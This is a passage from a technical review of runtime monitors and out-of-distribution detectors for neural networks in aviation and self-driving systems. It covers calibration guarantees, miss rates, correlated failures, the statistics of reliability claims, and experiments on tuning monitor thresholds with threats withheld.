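With 19 calibration images and $\alpha = 5\%$, the monitor rejects a new image that scores below all 19, because $p = 1/20 = 0.05$. If one calibration image scores lower than the new image, $p = 2/20 = 0.10$ and the monitor accepts it. If the new image is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration images, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a false alarm is one in 20. This holds for any score, even one that detects threats poorly.

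With $n$ calibration images, $p$ cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, so a strict limit on false alarms requires a large calibration set. At 10 images a second, one false alarm an hour is one in 36,000 images, which requires at least 35,999 calibration images. Successive frames from a single drive are poor calibration data because they are nearly identical.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that designers might have collected. With 999 calibration images and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, almost half of design teams would end up with an actual rate above 1%, and about 7% with a rate above 1.5%. Bates and colleagues therefore give a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of teams, such as 95%, though it sometimes detects fewer hazards.

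The argument does not limit the miss rate because it does not involve $Q$. A monitor that assigned scores at random would have a valid 5% false alarm rate and still miss 95% of threats of every kind. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, point out that knowing the normal data alone does not determine how well a score separates future anomalies from normal inputs. Without labelled anomalies, designers can show that some set-ups are bound to fail, but they cannot confirm that a given set-up will succeed.

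One such failure can occur when engineers review recordings in batches and want at most 10% of the alarms to be false on average. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a batch of 1,000, the standard procedure cannot raise an alarm unless at least ten inputs look suspicious. With a perfect anomaly score, it finds all the anomalies in a batch that contains ten, but Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate that it finds an average of 3.1% of them in a batch that contains five.

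### When normal conditions change

Even the false alarm guarantee fails if new normal inputs no longer resemble the calibration inputs. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) calibrated detectors on training data for a 10% false alarm rate, but the rate on test data averaged 19.4% across 96 combinations of model and dataset. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) describes a common cause of such mismatches. People often collect reference data in a special way to ensure it is normal, so it differs from what users later send.

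Designers can correct for a known change by giving some calibration inputs more weight. If snow is ten times as common on the new route, each snowy calibration image counts ten times as much relative to the others. But as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains, this works only if the calibration data already includes the new conditions, in this case snow. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) learns the weights as the signal changes. Its bound doesn't require old and new data to be interchangeable, but it too is a bound on false alarms.

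Recalibrating in operation without labels runs into a limit that Balachandran proved. Suppose a monitor's scores become more unusual after some months. The camera may have aged, so that normal images now look different. Or a new threat may have arrived whose images resemble the rarest normal ones. Both explanations can produce exactly the same stream of scores, and a procedure that sees only the scores has to set the same threshold for both. If it keeps false alarms at or below $\alpha$ in the case of the aged camera, the share of threats it detects in the other case is at most

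$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that come from the threat. For $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\pi = 5\%$ the limit is 69%, so the monitor misses at least 31%. For $\alpha = 1\%$ it misses at least 83%. These figures hold for the worst case, and threats that look less like normal inputs are easier to catch.

A monitor might instead gather its own examples of threats in operation, by storing the inputs that look most suspicious and comparing later inputs with them. Balachandran found that this can make detection much worse. When threats were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the stored "threats" were normal inputs, which made other normal inputs look suspicious and led the detector to store more of them. Its AUROC fell by 0.163 on average (0.114 in a repeat with fresh random seeds). Applying a strict test before storing each input stopped the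 decline but did not improve detection. This supports EASA's proposed ban on learning in operation, at least for monitors of this kind.

### Can an assessor check the assumptions?

Defenders of OOD detection can reasonably reply that the undetectable threats in the impossibility proofs are artificial, because constructing them requires knowing the monitor's score. Fog and overturned trucks don't adapt to a monitor, and images have structure that arbitrary points in input space lack. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties.

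The reply is weak against adversarial manipulation, where an opponent does choose the input. It also has natural counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability of clothing images and used it to detect handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.097, far worse than guessing, because the model rated most digits as more normal than the clothes, even though nobody had designed the digits to fool it. Training the model to give digits a low probability raised the AUROC to 1.000 and barely affected its fit to clothes, but that required examples of the threat. Other scores avoid this failure, so the case counts against assuming that natural inputs won't defeat a monitor rather than against monitors in general.

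An assessor could still accept a monitor on the condition that threats satisfy one of the assumptions that restore guarantees, but would then want evidence that the threats satisfy it.

Some assumptions are easy to check. Pixel values have a fixed range, so normal images lie within a region of known size. The set of normal raw images is not convex, because the point halfway between two runway photographs is a double exposure, which is not a normal image.

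The assumptions about threats are much harder to check. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that photographs of animals and vehicles never overlap with photographs of house numbers, but they call the assumption untestable. An assessor can measure how far fog, snow and every other known threat lie from the training images and use the smallest distance as a natural estimate of $r$, but the next threat could lie closer. The distance also depends on where the assessor measures it, because a network that has learned to ignore a detail may give two images nearly the same internal values, even if that detail makes one of them dangerous.

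Smoothness has a similar problem. Any finite sample is compatible with a density that has narrow spikes between the sampled points, and for an unforeseen threat there is no sample. Tuning a monitor on generic threat images replaces the explicit assumption with an implicit one that new threats will resemble the generic ones. Only tests on withheld threats can measure how much the tuning helps.

Balachandran describes a method that recalibrates a detector without labels. It kept false alarms below the 10% target in all 1,695 tests affected by drift, and typically detected about two thirds of the threats that a detector calibrated on the new normal data would have caught. However, its guarantee depends on a condition on how drift and threats affect the scores, and Balachandran acknowledges that nobody can verify this condition without labels. The alternative is to set by policy a maximum share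 of inputs assumed to be threats, such as 5%. Assessors can at least compare that figure with operating records, but it protects only the false alarm rate.

Hodge and colleagues want the system to log any violation that would invalidate its safety case. The system can do this for a limit on flying hours, but it may not for the assumption that every threat lies at least $r$ from normal inputs. A threat closer than $r$ violates that assumption, and the monitor is likely to accept it without an alarm. Finding such a threat requires evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor's score, such as data from a second sensor or human review of recorded inputs that the monitor accepted.

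## How much risk reduction a monitor can be shown to give

Even without a guarantee, an assessor may give a monitor safety credit if there is good evidence of how much it reduces the risk. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which the network produces dangerous wrong outputs and $m$ the monitor's miss rate on them. Dangerous outputs then get through undetected at the rate

$$\lambda_{\text{undetected}} = \lambda \times m$$

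If the network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses a fraction $m = 5\%$ of those failures, one gets through every 20,000 hours on average. The monitor has reduced the risk by a factor of $1/m = 20$, assuming the fallback works after every alarm and false alarms do no harm.

The relation holds by definition only if $m$ is the share of this network's failures in operation that the monitor accepts. A miss rate measured on other errors can be very different from $m$.

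### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose 99% of a landing camera's images are clear and 1% show fog. The network is wrong on 1 in 10,000 clear images and 1 in 10 foggy ones. The monitor misses 1% of the wrong outputs on clear images and 50% of those on foggy ones.

One team tests the network and finds it wrong on 0.11% of images. Another team tests the monitor by planting errors in an ordinary mix of images, nearly all of them clear, and measures a miss rate of 1.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 1.6 undetected errors per 100,000 images. The true figure is 50, about 31 times as many, because 91% of the network's errors occur in fog, where the monitor misses half of them.

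Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two components that fail on a random input with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the components' chances of failing on a given kind of input. The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other. In the fog example, the covariance accounts for more than 48 of the 50 undetected errors.

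Building the components separately does not remove this term. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is more likely to be hard, and the other program is more likely to fail on it too. In the best-known experiment on this, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A monitor that reads the network's internal values, or that was trained on the same images, has more in common with the network than those programs had with each other.

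Tests can easily miss such a dependence. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably still produce no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent.

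### How many failures a claim needs

Suppose a network fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and the target is one undetected failure in a billion hours, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. The monitor may then miss at most one failure in 10,000.

To support that claim, engineers can collect independent failures of the network and check that the monitor catches them all. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of catching $n$ failures in a row is $(1-m)^n$. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than $m$, this chance must be at most 5%, so

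$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Miss rate to support | Risk reduction | Failures needed, with no misses | Hours of operation to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 29 | 2.9 million |
| 1% | 100 times | 299 | 30 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 2,995 | 300 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 times | 29,956 | 3 billion |

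If the monitor misses even one failure during the test, the last row rises to about 47,000 failures.

To support the one-in-a-billion target directly, engineers would have to run the complete system for the same three billion hours without an undetected failure. Measuring the monitor separately therefore saves no time if they wait for failures to occur naturally. To save time, they have to produce failures faster, by simulating bad weather or altering images, and the result then holds only for the mix of threats they chose.

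The failures must also be independent. If a camera takes 10 images a second and the network misreads the same overturned truck for a minute, the 600 wrong outputs count as roughly one failure.

Published tests of monitors are often much smaller. In *Taming Silent Failures*, the FAME monitor caught 29 of 31 failures in 100 challenging scenarios, a miss rate of 6.5%. With so few failures, the true miss rate for such scenarios could be as high as 19% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), in which case the monitor would reduce risk only about fivefold. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, which helps engineers who want to repair the specification. Both still count as misses in a risk calculation, because the wrong outputs got through.

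### What tests of the whole system can show

Engineers could avoid the problem of dependence by testing the network and monitor together and counting only the failures that get past the monitor. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

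They also examined whether engineers could reach the target faster by repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. For one program tested this way, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target at ten inputs a second, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from $t_0$ hours without a failure. The chance of getting through another $t$ hours is

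$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as experience with similar designs. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and claims a median time to failure of a million hours must have more or less believed the claim before the test.

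Road safety targets are easier to test than aviation targets because human drivers fail more often than aircraft systems are allowed to. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

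Much larger fleets change this conclusion. At the same pace, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in 46 days, but they would already be on public roads and exposed to any new threat there. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had revisited the calculation with colleagues objects that it uses only a car's mileage and ignores everything else known about the car. Because manufacturers take many precautions before a car drives at all, the researcher argues that the calculation should instead measure how much the miles add to the confidence those precautions justify. Even then, the researcher finds that strong claims are hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the earlier confidence.

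*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. The aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods.

All these calculations assume that future conditions resemble those of the test, so they say little about threats that first appear afterwards.

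### Listed and unlisted threats

An overall miss rate can also hide a large difference between the threats that engineers listed and those they did not. Let $u$ be the share of the network's dangerous failures that come from unlisted threats. Then

$$m = (1-u)\,m_{\text{listed}} + u\,m_{\text{unlisted}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a monitor misses 1% of failures caused by listed threats and 60% of those caused by unlisted threats, and unlisted threats cause 10% of all failures. The overall miss rate is 0.9% + 6% = 6.9%, and unlisted threats account for about 87% of the misses.

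A team that tested only listed threats would report a miss rate of 1% and claim a hundredfold risk reduction, when the true reduction is about 14-fold. Further tuning that cut the miss rate on listed threats from 1% to 0.1% would lower the overall rate only to 6.1%, while halving the miss rate on unlisted threats would lower it to 3.9%. To reach an overall miss rate of one in 10,000, the monitor would have to miss fewer than one in 1,000 failures from unlisted threats, even if it caught every failure from listed ones.

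Engineers can estimate the share $u$ with a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation. They take $n$ recorded failures, sort them by cause and count the causes that appear exactly once, $f_1$. The chance that the next failure has a cause not yet on record is approximately

$$\hat{u} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 20 causes each appear exactly once among 200 failures, the estimated chance that the next failure has a new cause is 10%. If each of the 200 failures was equally likely to have come last, there was a 20 in 200 chance that the last one had a cause not seen before.

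The estimate requires a representative sample of failures, including those the monitor missed, so a log of alarms is not enough. It also depends on how finely engineers divide the causes. For example, they could count a stop sign on a moving truck and one on a parked truck as one cause or two, and counting them as two may increase the number of causes that appear only once.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use the same idea to judge whether a dataset covers the conditions a system will meet. They estimate how much of the system's operation will fall into conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples. In 1,533 recordings from wearable motion sensors, they distinguished 14 conditions by activity alone, 44 by activity and sensor tilt, and 78 when they also included how vigorous the movement was. With a still finer division of motion data, about 95% of operation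 fell into conditions with fewer than five examples.

They found the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that the method works across fields. But almost any small dataset gives a high figure if its categories are narrow enough. Their reported results also use observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing formula, so any condition that nobody has seen gets a frequency of zero.

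Even a good estimate of $u$ may not help engineers reduce it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost too much if there are very many rare ones. Suppose 1,000 different situations each make a car fail once in ten million hours. Together they cause a failure every 10,000 hours, but fixing one removes only 0.1% of the failures. The estimate also covers only how often unlisted threats cause failures, not the monitor's miss rate on them.

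### How a better network can make its monitor worse

Engineers improve a network mainly by training it on threats they know. In the illustrative example, 90 of every 100 failures come from listed threats, and the monitor misses 6.9 of the 100. Suppose retraining eliminates 81 of the 90. The network now fails 19 times where it used to fail 100 times, but the monitor still misses 6.1 failures. The failure rate has fallen by 81%, but the rate of undetected failures has fallen by only 12%. The monitor's miss rate has risen from 6.9% to 32%, although the monitor has not changed.

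In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) observed a stronger version of this effect in simulation. A neural network drove a car through a virtual town. The monitor, which used no machine learning, measured the distance and relative speed of obstacles with a laser scanner and braked if a crash was imminent. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed each drive with the monitor active, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash.

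These are the results for two of the five versions (a miss is any crash that the monitor failed to prevent, even if it raised an alarm):

| | Earlier network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Monitor's miss rate | 24% | 43% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
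| Monitor's miss rate | 25% | 40% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the later network crashed 26% less often than the earlier one when each drove alone, but 18% more often when each was paired with the monitor. The later network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and the monitor could not handle a larger share of the crashes that remained. An engineer who kept using the monitor's old miss rate after retraining would have underestimated the crash rate by an average of 39% across all traffic levels.

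The car was extremely unsafe, and Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect can occur, not as figures they expect to carry over to real vehicles. The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the network, though under the replay method it could not cause a crash by braking needlessly. The result still matters for safety credit because the monitor's miss rate depended on which network it was paired with, even though the monitor had its own sensor and no learned parts, as good practice recommends.

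### Monitors that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. They consider a monitor so simple that it may have no design faults at all, and ask for the probability $P_B$ that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would miss a failure. A hard input makes the network more likely to fail, but it cannot change whether the monitor's design contains a fault. They then assume the worst, that an imperfect monitor misses every failure. This gives an upper limit,

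$$\lambda_{\text{undetected}} \le M + \lambda \times P_B$$

where $M$ is the rate of undetected failures from anything the network and the monitor share, such as a sensor.

If the network fails once in 100,000 hours and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the second term is one failure in 100 million hours. If a shared sensor also causes an undetected failure once in ten million hours, the sensor accounts for most of the total, and a better monitor would hardly reduce that total.

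Engineers would have to support $P_B$ with mathematical proof, analysis and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. The assessor's beliefs about the network and the monitor can also be linked. Someone who sees the network fail may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then doubt the monitor too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to monitors that are only nearly perfect ("quasi-perfect"), but this difficulty remains.

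A monitor can also work exactly as specified and still check the wrong thing. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, a situation the monitor's designers had not anticipated.

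This argument cannot show that a learned OOD monitor reduces risk. Every such monitor misses some threat, so $P_B$ is 1 and the upper limit is no lower than the network's own failure rate. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) considers possible perfection unlikely for a neural network alone but potentially achievable with a runtime monitor, and notes that a monitor that rejects everything is perfectly safe. However, the monitors it describes record data or internal values seen during development, and one that accepts enough inputs to be useful will also accept some unrecorded ones.

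### Three positions on safety credit

Researchers draw different conclusions from all this about how much credit a monitor should earn.

Terrosi and colleagues would give a monitor no credit for reducing risk unless its miss rate has been measured. They argue that engineers must assess the network and monitor together, quantitatively, every time the network changes. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that the joint failures of redundant programs must be measured directly. Requiring a measured miss rate prevents the mistake in the fog example, but it also rules out credit where the targets are strictest, because nobody can collect 30,000 natural failures of a network that fails once in 100,000 hours.

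Others would credit a monitor with risk reduction in proportion to its test results. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures this by comparing a system with and without its monitor. The safety gain is the improvement from adding the monitor, the residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with a perfect network, and the availability cost is what the system loses through needless rejections. Dario and colleagues combined two monitors for their runway detector and cut its residual hazard on ordinary images from 0.202 to 0.127. *Taming Silent Failures* likewise relies on a 93.5% detection rate when it offers FAME as a safety mechanism.

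This approach is practical and makes the drawbacks of false alarms visible, but its safety scores cover only the threats identified in the preliminary safety analysis. An assessor could correct for this by assuming that the monitor misses every failure from an unlisted threat. If unlisted threats cause 10% of failures and the monitor misses 1% of the rest, it misses 10.9% overall, and the assessor would credit it with a ninefold risk reduction instead of a hundredfold one. Even if it caught every failure from the listed threats, the credited reduction would be at most tenfold.

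Littlewood and Rushby's argument supports claiming risk reduction only for simple, verified monitors of measurable effects, the kind of monitor that ASTM F3269 also relies on. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) takes a similar approach for self-driving systems. It pairs learned components with a separate safety layer that must not use outputs from upstream learned components, because using them would invalidate the safety guarantee. The guarantee does not cover every combination of failures among the learned components, but the design still reduces the risk in the cases it leaves out.

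For unforeseen threats, this third position has the best support, because a monitor that reliably measures the distance to a boundary doesn't need to recognise what is pushing the vehicle towards it. But simplicity is not enough. The laser monitor in the simulation measured a physical effect and had no learned parts, yet it failed to prevent between a quarter and almost half of the crashes. It would get no credit under Littlewood and Rushby's rule, because a single failure in testing shows that a monitor is not perfect.

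Under this position, learned monitors also get no credit for catching errors such as an overlooked aircraft or a pedestrian mistaken for a shadow, where there may be no simple measurement to check. For such errors, the corrected test-based credit is a reasonable compromise if the engineers can defend their estimate of the unlisted share and repeat the tests whenever they retrain the network.

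## Laboratory tests with threats withheld from tuning

Assessors who assume that a monitor misses every failure from an unlisted threat are being cautious, and surely too cautious for some monitors. Researchers can test this assumption by leaving a known threat out of the tuning and counting how many of the errors it causes get past the monitor. The most direct evidence comes from Dang and colleagues, who did this with 24 combinations of network and monitor.

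### Four sets of tuning data

The images came from three public collections and measured 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100 covers 100 kinds of object, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers. For each collection, Dang and colleagues used two trained networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet. The networks correctly label 92% to 93% of ordinary test images on CIFAR-10, 73% on CIFAR-100 and 88% to 89% on SVHN. The researchers fitted each network with four monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues, the maximum softmax probability and the energy score.

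Each collection had nine threats. Three were sets of images from new classes, three were changes in appearance (brightening, blurring and coarser pixels) and three were adversarial attacks. Every threat took a turn as the target, which makes 24 × 9 = 216 cases. In each case they set the threshold on four different sets of data:

| Tuning data | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|
| Normal images only | The team has no examples of any threat |
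| Normal images and the target threat | The safety analysis identified the threat that later occurs |
| Normal images and the other eight threats | The team has examples of generic threats, but not of the one that occurs |
| All of these | The team has examples of nine threats, and one of them occurs |

Each test used the same half of the normal images and the same half of the target threat's images, neither of which was used for tuning.

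The normal images used for tuning are half of the CIFAR-10 test set, or 5,000 images, and the networks misclassify 350 to 400 of them. The search for a threshold uses these mistakes as its examples of what to reject.

The search also needs a definition of the best threshold. Dang and colleagues began with F1, a common choice, which combines recall with precision, the share of rejected outputs that really were wrong:

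$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In 116 of 864 runs (216 cases with four sets of tuning data), the resulting threshold rejected every test image. This happens when wrong outputs are common in the data. Suppose 700 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 70%, so its F1 is 0.82. A monitor that catches 75% of the errors and rejects only 20% of the correct outputs is far more useful, but its F1 is slightly lower.

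They tried two remedies. One was to repeat examples of the rarer kind of output until wrong and correct outputs were roughly balanced, and then use F1. The other was to replace F1 with the geometric mean of recall and specificity:

$$g = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Rejecting everything gives a specificity of zero, so $g$ is zero too. The more useful monitor in the example gets 0.77.

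### Which data gave the best threshold

As expected, thresholds worked best when the team tuned them with both normal images and examples of the target threat. Many researchers tune on half of a set of threat images and test on the other half, so their results show how a monitor performs when its designers know the threat in advance. Dang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect comparable results without that knowledge.

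Thresholds were worse when tuned on all nine threats than when tuned on the target threat alone. When the other eight were in the tuning data, including the target as well made no detectable difference. Its examples were only a small part of the data and barely moved the threshold.

For a team that does not know the target threat, adding the eight other threats to the normal images helped when the threshold was tuned with rebalanced F1 but hurt when it was tuned with the geometric mean. Dang and colleagues therefore compared the better version of each approach. Normal images alone were clearly better when judged by the geometric mean (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰). That comparison favours the threshold tuned on the same measure, but adding the other threats had no significant advantage even when judged by F1 (p = 0.2). Dang and colleagues advise teams that do not know the threat to use normal data and the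 geometric mean.

The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct outputs, scored worse on both F1 and the geometric mean than a threshold tuned on the geometric mean, regardless of the data used. However, both measures reward a balance between misses and false alarms. A car or aircraft needs a false alarm rate far below 5%, so a threshold that scores well on these measures may be unusable on a vehicle.

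### How large the differences are

Dang and colleagues used rank tests to compare the four kinds of tuning data, ranking them within each case and then comparing their average ranks. Such a test can show that one approach usually beats another, but not by how much. The team released its raw results, but the paper prints actual rates for only one case, the Mahalanobis monitor on a CIFAR-10 ResNet under an adversarial attack called FGSM. They chose it from the cases with an AUROC above 0.8 because the approaches differed most there, so it exaggerates the typical difference.

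| Tuning data | Measure | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | Rebalanced F1 | 2.9% | 45.1% |
| Normal and target | Rebalanced F1 | 9.1% | 31.9% |
| Normal and others | Rebalanced F1 | 6.3% | 35.1% |
| Normal only | Geometric mean | 9.1% | 31.9% |
| Normal and target | Geometric mean | 12.1% | 28.7% |
| Normal and others | Geometric mean | 38.7% | 15.7% |

The AUROC is 0.848 in every row, but the miss rate varies by a factor of 13.

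Knowing the threat raised the geometric-mean score only slightly in this case, from 0.787 to 0.791. Dang and colleagues suspect that tuning on normal images worked so well because FGSM changes an image very little, so this case is a poor guide to how much a truly unanticipated threat would lower the score. All the results in the table are also far from practical. Even at the setting with the fewest false alarms, the monitor would reject more than one correct output a second on a camera that takes 10 images a second.

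The experiment also covers only classification of tiny images, with monitors published between 2016 and 2020. Its withheld threats resembled the other threats more than an unforeseen threat might. When the target was an adversarial attack, the eight other threats included two more adversarial attacks, and when the target was blur, they included coarser pixels. This similarity should have made generic threats look more helpful than they would be against something quite new, but they still did not reliably help.

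### Why unrelated threats mislead the search

In these tests, the monitor gives more suspicious inputs higher scores and rejects any input that scores above the threshold. This works acceptably on normal images because correct outputs mostly score low and wrong ones score higher.

Adding eight unrelated threats makes the scores of correct and wrong outputs overlap over a wide range. A brightened photograph of a truck looks unlike the training images and scores high, though the network may still label it correctly. An adversarial image can look almost untouched and score low, even though the network labels it wrongly. A search that uses the geometric mean raises the threshold to avoid flagging correct outputs on unusual images, and in the FGSM case the miss rate rose to 39%. A search that uses F1 lowers the threshold to catch errors on ordinary-looking images, which produces more false alarms.

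*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found a similar spread with several detectors on CIFAR-10. FGSM images and flipped photographs scored close to normal images, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored as much stranger. Every detector ranked them in much the same order, so switching detectors would probably not remove the problem.

Dang and colleagues suggest trying narrower groups of threats, such as adversarial attacks alone. But choosing a group requires a safety analysis that has already identified the kind of threat.

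Developers can also introduce generic threats earlier, while training the network itself. In a method called outlier exposure, they show the network unrelated images and train it to make low-confidence predictions on them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detectors, tested this method with outlier images whose classes never appeared in the test threats. It called test threats "near" if they resembled the normal images, such as pictures of other objects, and "far" if they did not, such as digits or textures.

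On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.95 for near threats and 0.96 for far ones, compared with 0.88 and 0.91 for the softmax score on an ordinary network. On a 200-class set of larger photographs, it raised the AUROC by only 0.02 for near threats and slightly lowered it for far ones.

So generic data can help in training even if it does not help with the threshold. How much it helps seems to depend on how closely it resembles the threat. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to "something else" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by over 10% on images whose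 appearance had changed, which the network might otherwise have labelled correctly.

### Are unfamiliar inputs the ones networks get wrong?

Most published monitors have been tested on how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. An assessor who relies on those results assumes that the network is nearly always wrong on unfamiliar inputs and right on familiar ones. The simulated perfect OOD monitor described earlier is evidence against this assumption, because it missed errors on familiar-looking images.

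Guérin and colleagues also asked whether OOD tests at least pick the right monitor. They compared six monitors in 54 scenarios, first on how well each separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones and then on how well each separated wrong outputs from correct ones. The two comparisons gave different orders. The box monitor caught the largest share of the network's errors, for instance, but it did not stand out when the task was to detect unfamiliar images. (The box monitor needs no threshold, and they gave each of the other five its best F1 threshold, so the test leaves out the difficulty that Dang and colleagues studied.)

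Designers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. One ResNet misclassified 127 of 50,000 training images, and such images tend to be outliers that stretch the monitor's boxes. Leaving them out takes almost no extra effort and raised the box monitor's average recall slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

A test from materials science suggests that the mismatch also occurs beyond small photographs. *MOOD* (2026) studied networks that predict material properties, using 264 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar data. The average error was larger on the unfamiliar data in 153 combinations. In the other 111, a monitor that rejected unfamiliar inputs would have discarded predictions that were, on average, no worse than those it kept.

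The detectors in that study also did badly at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Every detector that used no labelled examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of random guessing. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs had an AUROC close to 1 in several settings. In those settings, the networks' internal values contained the information needed to distinguish the two, but the detectors could not extract it without labelled examples.

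Li and colleagues found the same obstacle in image networks. They asked whether the usual scores measure unfamiliarity at all, but did not test whether unfamiliar inputs cause errors. The question matters directly for new classes, because a network is always wrong about a class it has no label for.

A network learns only the features it needs for its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the network's internal values for the two largely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. A network can also be confident about an input quite unlike its classes if the input shares the few features that matter for the decision. Monitors that read only the outputs of 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accepted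 over 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the usual 95% setting.

Even where the internal values differ, most of them are irrelevant to any one threat and add noise. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best exposed a given threat, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But those directions made detection of other threats worse, and finding them required examples of the threat. Detection improved slowly as networks grew. Even in the largest network, trained on images from across the internet, the internal values did not fully separate a hard set of new classes from the old ones. A simple classifier trained on those values, with labelled examples of both, still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC.

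Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs is "fundamentally flawed". For safety purposes that goes too far. A monitor that catches a third of the images from new classes still removes some risk, and they recommend training on many classes because it generally improves detection. They also object that output scores flag familiar images containing several objects, but a network may well misclassify those images, so the objection loses its force when the aim is to catch errors. Their results cast much more doubt on any attempt to predict how a monitor will perform against the next threat.

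### Is the best monitor for one threat the best for others?

A monitor that outperformed all others on every known threat would be a sensible choice for an unknown one. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, looked for such a monitor using 16 pairs of normal and unfamiliar image sets. The Mahalanobis distance came closest, outperforming the softmax score on 14 pairs and ODIN, a refined version of that score, on 12.

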